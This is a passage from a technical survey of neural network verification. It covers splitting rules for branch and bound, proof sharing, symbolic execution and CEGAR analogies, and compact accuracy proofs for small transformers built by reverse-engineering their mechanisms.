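| Benchmark | Problems | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead |
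|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 19 (0.5) | 24 (3.0) | 30 (29.0) | 47 (3.7) |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 82 (149.9) | 94 (238.1) | 80 (127.1) | 80 (114.9) |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 130 (14.9) | 141 (9.3) | 183 (100.5) | 192 (130.6) |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 405 (77.9) | 407 (83.1) | 370 (28.3) | 369 (30.3) |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 298 (72.5) | 295 (52.2) | 281 (30.1) | 286 (30.5) |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 240 (42.5) | 240 (40.9) | 248 (86.1) | 254 (94.0) |

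The paper's largest reported gain, 57% more solved instances, comes from NAP with BaBSR, where the number rose from 30 to 47. With several other depth settings, it rose only to 36. On the 2,000 MNIST problems, lookahead added 19 solutions to BaBSR and 10 to pseudo-impact. The average times are hard to compare because a rule that solves more of the difficult problems can have a higher average. In two individual cases, lookahead raised the time on an easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but cut the time on a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

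In α,β-CROWN the baseline was the stronger rule FSB, and the score measured improvements in the bounds instead of counting fixed neurons.

| Image classifier | Problems | Solved with FSB | Solved with lookahead | FSB, seconds | Lookahead, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 112 | 112 | 19.49 | 16.47 |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 72 | 59 | 60 | 22.83 | 21.87 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 83 | 83 | 7.58 | 6.03 |
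| CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 93 | 93 | 10.23 | 8.60 |
| CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 141 | 141 | 11.34 | 8.90 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 129 | 130 | 23.84 | 20.83 |

Here lookahead solved two more of the 1,072 problems and was faster on all six classifiers. Compared with a good existing rule, the second step of lookahead mostly saved time and rarely changed what the verifier could prove.

### A learned splitting rule

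Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a splitting rule for Marabou. Their agent takes as input the neurons' ranges, their scores under the existing rules and some facts about the current search. It then picks a neuron and one of its phases to explore. When the search below that choice is complete, the agent receives a penalty of

(splits actually made) / (2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of neurons that still had no fixed phase. With ten such neurons, finishing after 31 splits brings a penalty of 31/1,023, or about 0.03, while exploring the full tree brings a penalty of 1. The agent first imitates existing rules and then learns from its own searches. Training used about 5% of the problems in each set and took about two hours.

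The tests used ACAS Xu networks, with a one-hour limit per problem. Every run used pseudo-impact for the first three splits and the rule under test for the rest. The average times in the table count each unsolved problem as one hour.

| Rule | Safety problems solved, of 170 | Average seconds | Robustness problems solved, of 2,970 | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
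| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

The learned rule solved the most problems in both sets. On the robustness problems, it took 5.88% less time than polarity and 56.20% less than pseudo-impact. According to the abstract, it also needed fewer solver iterations than other rules, but polarity needed fewer than the learned rule in both sets. The advantage over the best simple rule is therefore modest. The experiments also do not test whether the learned rule works on other kinds of networks.

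This agent learns the order in which to split neurons, but the cases are still neuron phases. A bad choice can therefore waste time without leaving any inputs uncovered. A verifier could use learned features just as safely to help choose which neurons to split first.

### Splits closer to learned features

Some verification methods group internal states by something other than the phase of one neuron or the range of one input. As early as 2016, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues divided hidden activations into separate groups called features in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They selected the activations furthest from their layer's average and allowed each to vary within a range. If the groups have sizes d₁, …, d_m and act independently, a problem of size 2^(d₁ + … + d_m) becomes separate problems of sizes 2^d₁, …, 2^d_m. For three groups of ten activations, this replaces about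 a billion combinations with 3 × 1,024 = 3,072.

The saving depends on the groups being independent, which Huang and colleagues assumed. Suppose the network makes a mistake only if u + v > 1.5, where u and v belong to different groups and each ranges from 0 to 1. Varying either one with the other fixed at 0 reveals no mistake, but the network makes one when both are 1. A proof that treats sparse features separately can miss such mistakes unless it also bounds how the features' effects combine.

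An activation pattern defines a region containing every input that puts a chosen set of neurons into specified phases. A full pattern is to a ReLU network what a path condition is to a program. A partial pattern covers more inputs but leaves other neurons unstable. According to Davis and colleagues, the NAP regions are broad and numerically difficult, and even their best method solved only 47 of the 235 problems. Grouping inputs by shared internal activity therefore doesn't by itself make a region easy to bound. A list of active sparse features would define a similar region, with the added difficulty that the features are not part of the network.

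Fukuda and colleagues split on Δx, the difference between a neuron's inputs in two runs of the same network, which no single neuron computes. They compared two runs because they wanted to prove that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. Let Δy be the difference between the neuron's outputs in the two runs. If Δx can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the standard linear bounds allow Δy to be between −0.5 and 0.5 even when Δx = 0, although its true value is then 0. Splitting on the sign of Δx removes this error. If Δx ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ Δy ≤ Δx, and if Δx ≤ 0, then Δx ≤ Δy ≤ 0.

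They compared these relational splits with two rules that split on individual neurons. One rule uses the ordinary BaBSR score, and the other uses a score adapted to pairs of runs. The table counts only the solved problems that needed splitting.

| Benchmark | Relational splits | Single neurons, ordinary score | Single neurons, adapted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 23 | 27 |
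| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 6 | 8 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| CIFAR | 23 | 28 | 31 |

The results on CIFAR, the exception, depended on how far apart the two inputs could be. At a distance of 1/256 per pixel, relational splits solved 5 problems and each of the other rules solved 16. At 3/256, relational splits solved 8 and the others 4 each. Small input differences give narrow ranges for Δx, so a relational split has less error to remove. The method is also incomplete, because knowing the sign of every Δx does not fix the neurons' phases. Still, these are the most encouraging results here for feature-based splits, because they show that splitting on a derived quantity can work much better than splitting on a single neuron if the quantity matches the property. However, unlike a sparse feature, which is learned from data, the difference between two runs is an exact quantity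 that follows from the theorem.

### Reusing a case inside the network

A template is a region of internal states that a verifier has already proved safe and can reuse. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced a framework for sharing proofs this way. The verifier stores a range for every neuron at some middle layer and proves that all activations within those ranges lead to a correct output. For a new problem, it propagates the input region only as far as that layer. If the resulting ranges fit inside the template, the proof is finished without computing the remaining layers. The new input region need not lie inside the one that produced the template. The paper suggests that this works partly because the activations of similar images move closer together as they pass through the network.

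Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when templates save time. If a share ρ of the problems fits a template at layer k of a network with L layers, the saving before overheads is

ρ(L − k)/L.

Deeper templates tend to fit more often, but they leave fewer layers to skip. In a seven-layer network, a template at layer 2 that fits 80% of problems saves 57% of the work, while a template at layer 5 that fits 95% saves only 27%.

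The experiments covered twelve networks with up to 750,000 problems each, and the share of problems that fitted a template ranged from 0% to about 99%. This share could depend heavily on the choice of layer. On an MNIST network trained against adversarial attacks, it was 0.5% when layers 2 and 3 were fixed in advance and 88.7% when the layers and number of templates were chosen automatically. The share also depended on how neuron values were bounded. On an ordinary MNIST network, automatic selection reached 90.2% with bounds that track dependence between neurons, and 0% with plain intervals.

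Das and colleagues trace much of this variation to unstable neurons. Any neuron that is unstable in one of the problems a template contains must also be unstable in the template. If the problems have different unstable neurons, a template wide enough for all of them has too many unstable neurons for the verifier to prove it safe. The fixed policy sometimes made verification slower than using no templates. The automatic method was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy, partly because it turns templates off when a small sample suggests they will not help.

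A prover that splits on sparse features would also have to compute the activation ranges and check that they are narrow enough for a useful proof, because a human-readable label does not guarantee that inputs with the same active features have similar activations.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues report that the networks entered in the 2026 competition range from 100 parameters (trained weights and biases) to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet16. The tools may not be able to settle every problem about these networks. The competition's 3,618 problems had a combined time budget of 147.5 hours, or less than two and a half minutes each on average.

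Parameter counts also make verifiers look closer to handling general-purpose models than they are. The largest network in one benchmark has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and another benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters in which only five inputs vary. The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark take 3,072 inputs but have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs, and no attention layers.

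GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and over two million times as many as the networks in the ViT benchmark. Size is not the only thing that makes language models harder to verify. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, fewer than VGGNet16, but Ladner and Althoff had to analyse it one layer at a time.

The theorems would also have to cover far more inputs. Most image benchmarks involve small changes to one picture. A useful guarantee for a language model might have to cover every prompt of a given length, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Fixing ReLU phases leaves the softmax in attention nonlinear, although α,β-CROWN can also branch on some smooth functions.

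## How symbolic execution splits: program paths and learned predicates

Software verification faced exponentially many cases long before anyone tried to verify neural networks. Symbolic execution, a method from the mid-1970s, splits a program's inputs according to the branches they take. A ReLU network is also a program with branches, so program analysts' methods for reducing the number of cases apply to it too. These methods also suggest what a learned feature would have to do to help.

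### One case for each path

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, begin with a small function of two integers a and b, which amounts to this:

```
x = 1, y = 0
if a ≠ 0:
    y = x + 3
    if b = 0:  x = 2(a + b)
assert x ≠ y
```

To find out whether the last line can fail, symbolic execution follows both sides of each branch and records the constraints an input must satisfy to take each side. The constraints collected along one path are its path condition.

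| Path condition | Final x | Final y | Can x equal y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b = 0 | 2(a + b) | 4 | Yes, at a = 2 and b = 0 |

The three path conditions cover every input. On the third path, a constraint solver finds the failure by looking for values that satisfy both the path condition and 2(a + b) = 4. Two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, so random testing would almost certainly miss the failure.

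Each further branch can double the number of paths, so n branches in a row can produce 2ⁿ paths. Because of this path explosion, Baldoni and colleagues think exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. Many tools therefore use concolic execution, which combines concrete and symbolic execution. They run the program on actual numbers, record the path condition, negate one of its constraints and solve for a new input. For example, a = 1 and b = 1 follow the second path. Negating b ≠ 0 gives a new input such as a = 1 and b = 0, which follows the third path.

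### A network's paths are its activation patterns

A ReLU is an if statement that outputs z if z > 0 and 0 otherwise. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) therefore has two branches and four conceivable paths. Positive x activates the first neuron, negative x activates the second, x = 0 activates neither, and no input activates both. In general, a path condition contains one inequality for each neuron, either zᵢ > 0 or zᵢ ≤ 0, and these inequalities make up the activation pattern. Path explosion and the 2ᴺ patterns of a network with N neurons are thus the same problem. Feedforward networks are easier in one respect, because they have no loops and therefore have finitely many paths.

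In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) carried out this translation with a tool called DeepCheck. Their network classified handwritten digits with 92% accuracy and had 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten neurons. Even at this size, building and solving a single path condition could strain standard tools, so they followed only the paths of ten images, one for each digit. For each image, they left one pixel free and used a solver to search for a value that kept the activation pattern but changed the label. Every image had at least one such pixel. The images of 2, 3 and 6 had exactly one, and the image of 7 had 47. When they freed two pixels from the 39 that their method ranked as most important, between 48 and 651 of the 741 possible pairs changed the label.

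*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the method to generate tests. Its tool, DeepConcolic, starts from an existing input and looks for a new one that reverses the phase of one chosen neuron. It keeps all neurons in earlier layers in their current phases, so the chosen neuron's input is a linear function of the network's input. It can then search for the new input by solving a linear program. If the program has no solution, the neuron may still change phase under another pattern of phases in the earlier layers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that DeepConcolic reached high coverage and found adversarial examples. It also describes tests for discrimination, which look for two inputs that differ only in an attribute such as race or gender but get different decisions.

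According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), current concolic methods still aim to cover neuron activations, a rather shallow description of what a network does. Testers could instead try to cover combinations of sparse features, which might produce more varied tests, but the tests would still not be a proof.

### Why one test does not settle a class

Testers often use equivalence partitioning, in which they divide the inputs into classes they expect the program to treat alike and run one or a few members of each. Checking one example for every combination of active sparse features would be a version of this.

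Testing one input from each class can miss a bug, as the function above shows. Its three path conditions are natural classes, and the inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) cover one each. All three tests pass and together they run every line, but the function still fails at (2, 0). Inputs on the same path go through the same calculation but can get different answers. Gopinath and colleagues found this in a network too, where each of their altered images shared an activation pattern with the original but received a different label.

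Testing one member of a class can count towards a proof only if the prover also bounds how much the output varies within the class. If the outputs of any two members differ by at most δ, and one member's output is at most c − δ, then every member's output is at most c. Proving the bound δ is much harder than running the test. For a class of inputs with the same active latents, δ would have to allow for different strengths of those latents and for everything in the activations that the latents leave out.

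### Merging paths

Symbolic execution can reduce path explosion by joining paths again after a branch. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a function that doubles y if x < 5 and triples it otherwise. After the branch, the analysis can keep one state, in which y is "2y if x < 5, else 3y", instead of two. The path condition becomes "x < 5 or x ≥ 5", which is always true. Merging after each of twenty such branches in a row leaves one state instead of about a million separate paths.

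Because the merged state is exact, merging leaves the solver with a harder formula. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) describes a loop that produces about m states and whose merged formula grows at least quadratically in m. Some tools therefore merge two states only if later branches rarely use the variables in which the states differ. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) concludes that merging and pruning make it feasible to analyze larger programs but do not fully solve path explosion.

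Merging a ReLU's two phases exactly doesn't simplify anything, because the merged expression, "z if z > 0, else 0", is the ReLU itself. Verifiers merge the phases approximately whenever they leave an unstable neuron unsplit and bound it with a chord. A case defined by a learned feature would merge paths in the same way, but on a larger scale. In the earlier example with a hundred pairs of neurons, the middle case merged all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, which was harmless only because the values there were small. A feature that groups many activation patterns is useful for a proof only if the bound is still tight enough after merging.

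Program analysts can also use the property being checked to decide which paths to treat alike. Suppose an error occurs only if y > 100 at some line, and one path reaches that line with y = 3. The analysis can store the weaker condition y ≤ 100, which is enough to rule out the error, and skip a later path that reaches the line with y = 7. Baldoni and colleagues note that in the best case this exponentially reduces the number of paths to explore.

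### Adding a predicate when a proof fails

Predicate abstraction goes further and discards most of the program's state from the start. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the variables, such as x = y. The abstract program tracks only which predicates are true and allows every step that this information does not rule out. It therefore includes all of the real program's behaviour, and possibly more, so a safety proof for the abstract program also holds for the real one. With k predicates there can be 2ᵏ abstract states at each line, so the prover needs to keep the number of predicates small.

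Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, made into an automatic method, chooses them by trial and error. Chaki, Clarke and colleagues, in *Predicate Abstraction with Minimum Predicates*, illustrate the loop with this program, where the task is to prove that line L4 never runs:

```
L0: x = 1
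L1: y = 1
L2: if x = y:
L3:     y = 1
    else:
L4:     y = 2
```

The first iteration starts with no predicates.

1. **Abstract.** Without predicates, the abstract program knows only the order of the lines and can take either side of the branch.
2. **Verify.** The proof fails, with the counterexample L0, L1, L2, L4.
3. **Check.** The prover works backwards to see whether the real program can follow this route. Reaching L4 requires x ≠ y at L2. Before y = 1 ran, that meant x ≠ 1, and before x = 1 ran, it meant 1 ≠ 1. This is impossible, so the counterexample is spurious.
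4. **Refine.** The prover adds x = y at L2. To know whether this is true, it also needs x = 1 at L1.

On the second pass, x = 1 is true after L0, so x = y is true after L1. The abstract program can no longer reach L4, and the proof is complete.

Splitting on the sign of x in the earlier |x| example follows the same loop. The loose bound of 2 comes from a spurious counterexample in which both neurons equal 1, and the predicate x ≥ 0 rules it out.

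### Counterexample-guided refinement on networks

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, applied CEGAR by merging neurons. They first rewrote the network so that increasing any given neuron's value could only raise the output or only lower it, which could make the network up to four times larger. They then merged similar neurons, choosing the new weights so that the smaller network's output was never below the original's. Any upper bound on the smaller network's output therefore also holds for the original.

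When the smaller network gives a spurious counterexample, the method splits a neuron off from a merged one. In one example, three merged neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2 on the counterexample, while the merged neuron has the value 4. The method multiplies each neuron's difference from the merged value by the largest change in its incoming weights. This gives scores of 9, 0 and 4, so the method splits off the first neuron.

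Elboher and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou and gave each problem up to 20 hours. On 90 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, the combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On 900 robustness problems, the combination solved 805 and Marabou alone solved 893, but on the problems both solved, the combination's median time was 0.026 seconds, compared with 15.07 for Marabou alone. Starting from the coarsest network was nearly always faster than starting from a more careful abstraction, even though it could need more refinement. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) later reported large speedups for Marabou and Planet with different merging steps, especially on difficult problems.

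A proof that uses a simplified network has two parts. One shows that the property holds for the simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network allows everything the original can do. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) separates these parts explicitly. A proof that replaces activations with sparse features also needs the second part.

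Branch and bound can also use failed proofs more directly to choose splits. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) find the input at which the verifier's linear bound is worst and split the neuron that contributes most to the error there. In their example, neuron A has an input range from −2 to 18 and neuron B from −4 to 4, with equal weights. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and its chord is too high by 1, while B's input is 0 and its chord is too high by 2. Splitting B therefore removes more of the error, although A has the wider range. The example is weaker evidence against BaBSR, the splitting rule they compare with, because the largest gap under the chord is 1.8 for A and 2 for B, which also favours B.

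The table gives the mean number of branches in their experiments, with the slower rule FSB for comparison.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 |

The counterexample contributed little to the improvement on the Deep network. When Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the region instead of at the counterexample, the mean rose only from 8 to 11. Most of the gain came from ignoring errors that the verifier can reduce without splitting. The counterexample mattered more on the Wide network, where using the centre raised the mean from 52,884 to 79,847.

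### Features chosen before the property

CEGAR adds a predicate because a particular proof failed without it. A sparse autoencoder learns latents that reconstruct activations well with only a few active at once. Its training doesn't use the property being proved, so a latent can be very useful for reconstruction but irrelevant to the proof.

The two tests can give very different results. Suppose an activation vector has two independent parts, u spread evenly between −10 and 10, and v spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Leaving out u adds about 33 to the mean squared error, while leaving out v adds about 0.003, so an autoencoder that has to limit its latents will drop v. But if the next layer multiplies v by 100, v affects the output as much as u does, and a failed proof would soon reveal that v matters.

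But a failed proof does not always lead to the best predicate. In the example with a hundred pairs, the spurious counterexample has both neurons of a pair active together, so the obvious repair is to split on the sign of that pair's zᵢ, then do the same for the next pair. Nothing in the counterexample singles out the shared direction s. A method that reconstructs all the zᵢ from a few numbers is more likely to find s, because with independent uniform inputs s accounts for two thirds of the variance of every zᵢ.

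This suggests using latents as a pool of candidates and using failed proofs to select from it. Chaki and colleagues did something similar for C programs, with the program's own branch conditions as the pool. Ordinary CEGAR can collect unnecessary predicates. For example, it may add p₁ to remove one spurious counterexample and later p₂ to remove another, although p₂ alone would have removed both. Their method looks for the smallest set that removes all the spurious counterexamples found so far. On 26 test programs, most of them from the security library OpenSSL, this cut the average number of selected branch conditions from 22 to 3 and the average time from 1,804 to 207 seconds, with runs stopped after three hours. A few programs took longer, including one that went from 71 to 205 seconds. If the whole pool is not enough for a proof, the method returns "unknown". In that case, a prover that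 draws on latents could go back to splitting on neuron phases.

The main argument for choosing features in advance is that one set can be used to prove many properties. Suppose training takes effort D, and proving a property takes effort R from scratch and S with the features available. If S is smaller than R, training reduces total effort once more than D/(R − S) properties are proved. Effort here means the work of finding proofs, since training adds nothing to the length of a finished proof.

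Software verification offers some evidence that predicates are worth saving. In *Reusing Precisions for Efficient Regression Verification*, Beyer, Löwe and colleagues (2013) stored the predicates from one proof and reused them on later versions of the same program. They tested this on 1,119 revisions of 59 Linux device drivers. For one driver, a typical later revision needed 24 refinements and about 10 seconds from scratch, but no refinements and 3.5 seconds with the saved predicates. Across all the drivers, they report an average speedup of 3.7 times for predicate analysis and 1.4 times for a method that tracks the exact values of variables. Márk Somorjai, who recently repeated the study with Marie-Christine Jakobs, still found benefits in most cases, but they were smaller because refinement has become faster.

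In the drivers, the program changed while the specification stayed the same. Sparse features would have to help prove new properties of a fixed network, even though none of those properties were used to choose the features.

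## Case splits found by reverse-engineering small transformers

People can also choose cases by working out how a trained network computes its answers. Gross and colleagues tried this on the small transformers mentioned earlier, which report the largest of four numbers. They sorted the inputs according to how the network works and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.31% on average, using about four million times less computation than running the model on every input. When they cut the number of cases further, the guarantee became much weaker. Two related studies instead used symmetry to cover thousands of inputs with one calculation.

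### A program, a theorem and a run

A compact proof has three parts:

- a program C that takes the weights of any model with a given architecture and returns a number
- a theorem that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are
- a record of running C on one particular model.

People prove the theorem once, and it applies to every model with that architecture. The theorem is much shorter than the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues use the length of the run as the length of the proof, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications).

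The explanation of the network guides the choice of program, but the proof must not depend on the explanation being true. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the program takes a description of the network's mechanism as an extra input and must output a valid lower bound for every possible description, including false ones. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound useless but not false. The max-of-four proofs still have a gap, because Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

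### How the network finds the largest number

The network has one attention head and no MLP. It reads the four numbers as tokens and gives its answer at the last token, called the query token. The head takes an attention-weighted average of the tokens' contributions to each possible answer's score.

Gross and colleagues studied one trained model closely and found two regularities. Raising a token by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of the query token. When the head attends to a token, it mostly raises the output score for that same number. The largest token therefore gets most of the attention, and the network copies it to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers. Summary measurements showed the same mechanism in all 151 models they trained, each from a different random seed.

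### Sorting the inputs by their maximum

With a vocabulary of v tokens there are v⁴ inputs, which is 16,777,216 for v = 64. Gross and colleagues sort them by three facts:

- the maximum, m
- the query token, q
- the number c of tokens outside the query position that are smaller than m.

Every input has exactly one value of each, so the cases cover every input without overlapping. As a check, (m + 1)⁴ − m⁴ inputs have maximum m, and summing over m from 0 to 63 gives all 64⁴ inputs. The sorting produces 6,301 nonempty cases.

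In the case m = 50, q = 20 and c = 2, each input has 50 and two smaller numbers, x and y, in the first three positions, followed by 20. The 50 can be in any of the three positions, and x and y can each take 50 values, so the case has 3 × 50² = 7,500 inputs.

The prover can settle this case with only 50 tests. Gross and colleagues proved that replacing y with a second x, and replacing x with a second y, never both reduce the amount by which attention raises any given wrong answer's score relative to the right answer's. An input with x and y is therefore no worse than the worse of the two inputs that repeat one of them. If the network passes the test for a pair of 30s and for a pair of 41s, it is also right when one token is 30 and the other is 41.

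If 48 of the 50 values pass, the network is guaranteed to be right on all 3 × 48² = 6,912 inputs built from those values, and the prover counts the other 588 as wrong. Each test uses the least favourable ordering of the tokens, so the prover doesn't need to test the orderings separately.

Across all cases this takes 178,816 tests, about 94 times fewer than the number of inputs. The number of tests grows in proportion to v³, because m, q and the repeated token can each take up to v values. The prover also reduces the computation in each test by calculating the attention scores and token contributions once and looking them up afterwards.

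This proof uses little knowledge of the network. It relies on the answer being an attention-weighted average plus a small direct effect of the query token, but it doesn't assume that larger tokens get more attention. It also needs the theorem about repeated tokens. Without it, the proof could use only the simpler argument that an average is never worse than its worst term. That argument doesn't rule out the network ignoring the maximum, so it would guarantee only 0% accuracy.

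The same split also works for longer inputs. On models trained to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it guaranteed accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% on average, in under two minutes. Running a 20-number model on every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

### Fewer cases and weaker guarantees

To go below v³, the prover can't test every smaller token separately for each maximum and query. Attention rises with token size, and a token four below the maximum gets less than 1% of the maximum's attention weight, so its contribution hardly matters. The prover can therefore put all sufficiently small tokens into one case and assume the worst contribution any of them could make.

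For each combination of m, q and c, Gross and colleagues choose a gap g, usually between 1 and 5, and merge all tokens of m − g or less. The prover counts any input with a token inside the gap as wrong. These were about 6.9% of all inputs for the model they studied closely. Finding good gaps can take more computation than running the model on every input, but the proof only has to store the gaps and check that they work.

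The table shows some of their 102 proof strategies, with guarantees averaged over the 151 models. The number of tokens, k, is 4, and the dimension of the network's internal vectors, d, is 32.

| Strategy | Growth of computation | Approximate FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | v⁵kd | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Test each smaller token | v³k² | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Merge small tokens | v²k² + v²d | 2 million | 70.2% |
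| Merge small tokens, without averaging | v²k² + v²d | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also bound attention more cheaply | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2 million | 31.6% |

Merging the small tokens reduced the computation about sixteenfold but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. The last two strategies saved almost no computation at v = 64, and simplifying attention took more FLOPs. They would help only with larger vocabularies, and even then the v²d term would remain, because Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying with less computation.

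The averaging in the table accounts for a dependence between quantities that separate bounds ignore. Ignoring a similar dependence made the interval bound for |x| too loose. Suppose a score is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f rises from about 0 to 10 as y increases and g falls from about 0 to −10. The sum always stays near 0. If the prover minimises f and g separately, it gets about −10, because it uses a small y for f and a large y for g. Trying every x, y and z together would be exact but slow. Instead, the prover averages f over x for each y, adds this average to g, and minimises the result. It then has to bound only the small difference between f and its average separately. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% without adding any cases.

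### Structureless noise

Simplifying attention causes another problem. The head's scores, before it converts them into weights, form a 64 × 64 matrix with a row for each query token and a column for each token the head can attend to. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, whose rows are all multiples of a single row, and its singular values measure how large these pieces are. In the closely studied model, the largest singular value is about 7,440 and the next is just under 15. The largest piece contains the rule that larger tokens get more attention, and the rest looks mostly like random noise.

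The prover can work out the main piece with little computation, but the proof also needs a guarantee that the remainder is small. The score matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, and the obvious way to get this guarantee is to multiply them together, but that takes computation proportional to v²d, which the prover was trying to avoid.

Bounding the remainder without multiplying the matrices is difficult because a proof can't assume that random errors will cancel out. A sum of 32 random terms, each +1 or −1, is typically about 5.7 in size, but a bound that ignores the signs must allow for 32. In a chain of four matrices, the bound can loosen in this way at every multiplication.

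The table gives bounds on how much the remainder can change the difference between two scores in the same row. For comparison, raising a token by 1 raises its score by about 7.

| How the prover bounds the remainder | Growth of computation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all four matrices | v²d | 1.85 |
| Multiplies some of them first | vd² | 5.67 |
| Bounds each matrix separately, entry by entry | vd | 97 |
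| Uses only the overall size of each matrix | vd | 2,732 |

The head usually scores the larger of two tokens higher, and a change of 1.85 is too small to reverse that. With a bound of 97, the prover can't rule out that the head gives a token 13 below the maximum a higher score than the maximum. Tokens 0 and 63 differ in score by about 435, and the last bound is several times that. The average guarantee fell from 67.5% with the second method to 31.6% with the third.

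Splitting the inputs more finely doesn't solve this. Every case relies on the same remainder, and if the prover calculates it separately for each pair of tokens, it has to multiply out the matrix anyway. A better explanation might help if the remainder has hidden structure, and there is a hint that it does. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainder matrices with random values, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value is about four standard deviations higher. They suspect that training allows larger errors on larger numbers because the gap to the next-largest number tends to be wider there.

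They nevertheless think that many networks may have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up, and suggest relaxing worst-case guarantees to heuristic arguments about typical behaviour. The slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* add that most interpretability work glosses over such noise. A proof that uses sparse features has a similar problem with reconstruction error.

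The quality of the explanation still mattered. For the simplest strategy that treats the attention matrix as one piece, models whose matrix was closer to a single piece tended to get better guarantees, and this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

### One calculation for 14,400 inputs

Symmetry can reduce the number of cases without merging inputs that the network treats differently. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs (x, y). The correct answer for each pair is xy, the permutation that results from combining x and y.

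According to their explanation, the network's score for an answer z depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x and y⁻¹ undoes y:

score of z = F(x⁻¹zy⁻¹).

If z is the right answer xy, the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity permutation e, which leaves every object in place. The right answer therefore gets the score F(e) for every pair of inputs, and the 119 wrong answers get the other 119 values of F, in a different order for each pair. This makes the margin between the right answer and its nearest rival the same for all 14,400 pairs, so one run of the network is enough to calculate it.

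The symmetry comes from the neurons' weights, which correspond to a small set of vectors that permutations only rearrange, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network adds up terms for every pair of vectors in the set, so changing x or y mostly reorders the terms.

A trained network follows this pattern only approximately, so the program builds an idealised network with exact symmetry and finds its margin in one run. It then bounds how far the trained network's scores can be from the idealised ones on each pair. If the margin exceeds this bound, the trained network must give the right answer for that pair. For n permutations and a fixed number of neurons, the computation grows as n² instead of n³. With 120 permutations, the average time fell from 2.20 to 0.75 seconds.

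The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half the networks got nearly 100% and the rest got 0%. Wu and colleagues found by inspection that their explanation didn't hold for 45 of the 100 networks, some of which lacked part of the set of pairs. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

They also tried to build a proof from an earlier explanation, which is closer to using features as cases. In these networks, each neuron responds in roughly the same way to all permutations in certain groups, called cosets, so the proof might only need to test one member of each coset instead of every permutation. This proof guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The idealised networks had a positive margin, but the bound on their distance from the trained networks was much larger, because the coset explanation leaves many of the weights unspecified and the proof had to allow for the worst case.

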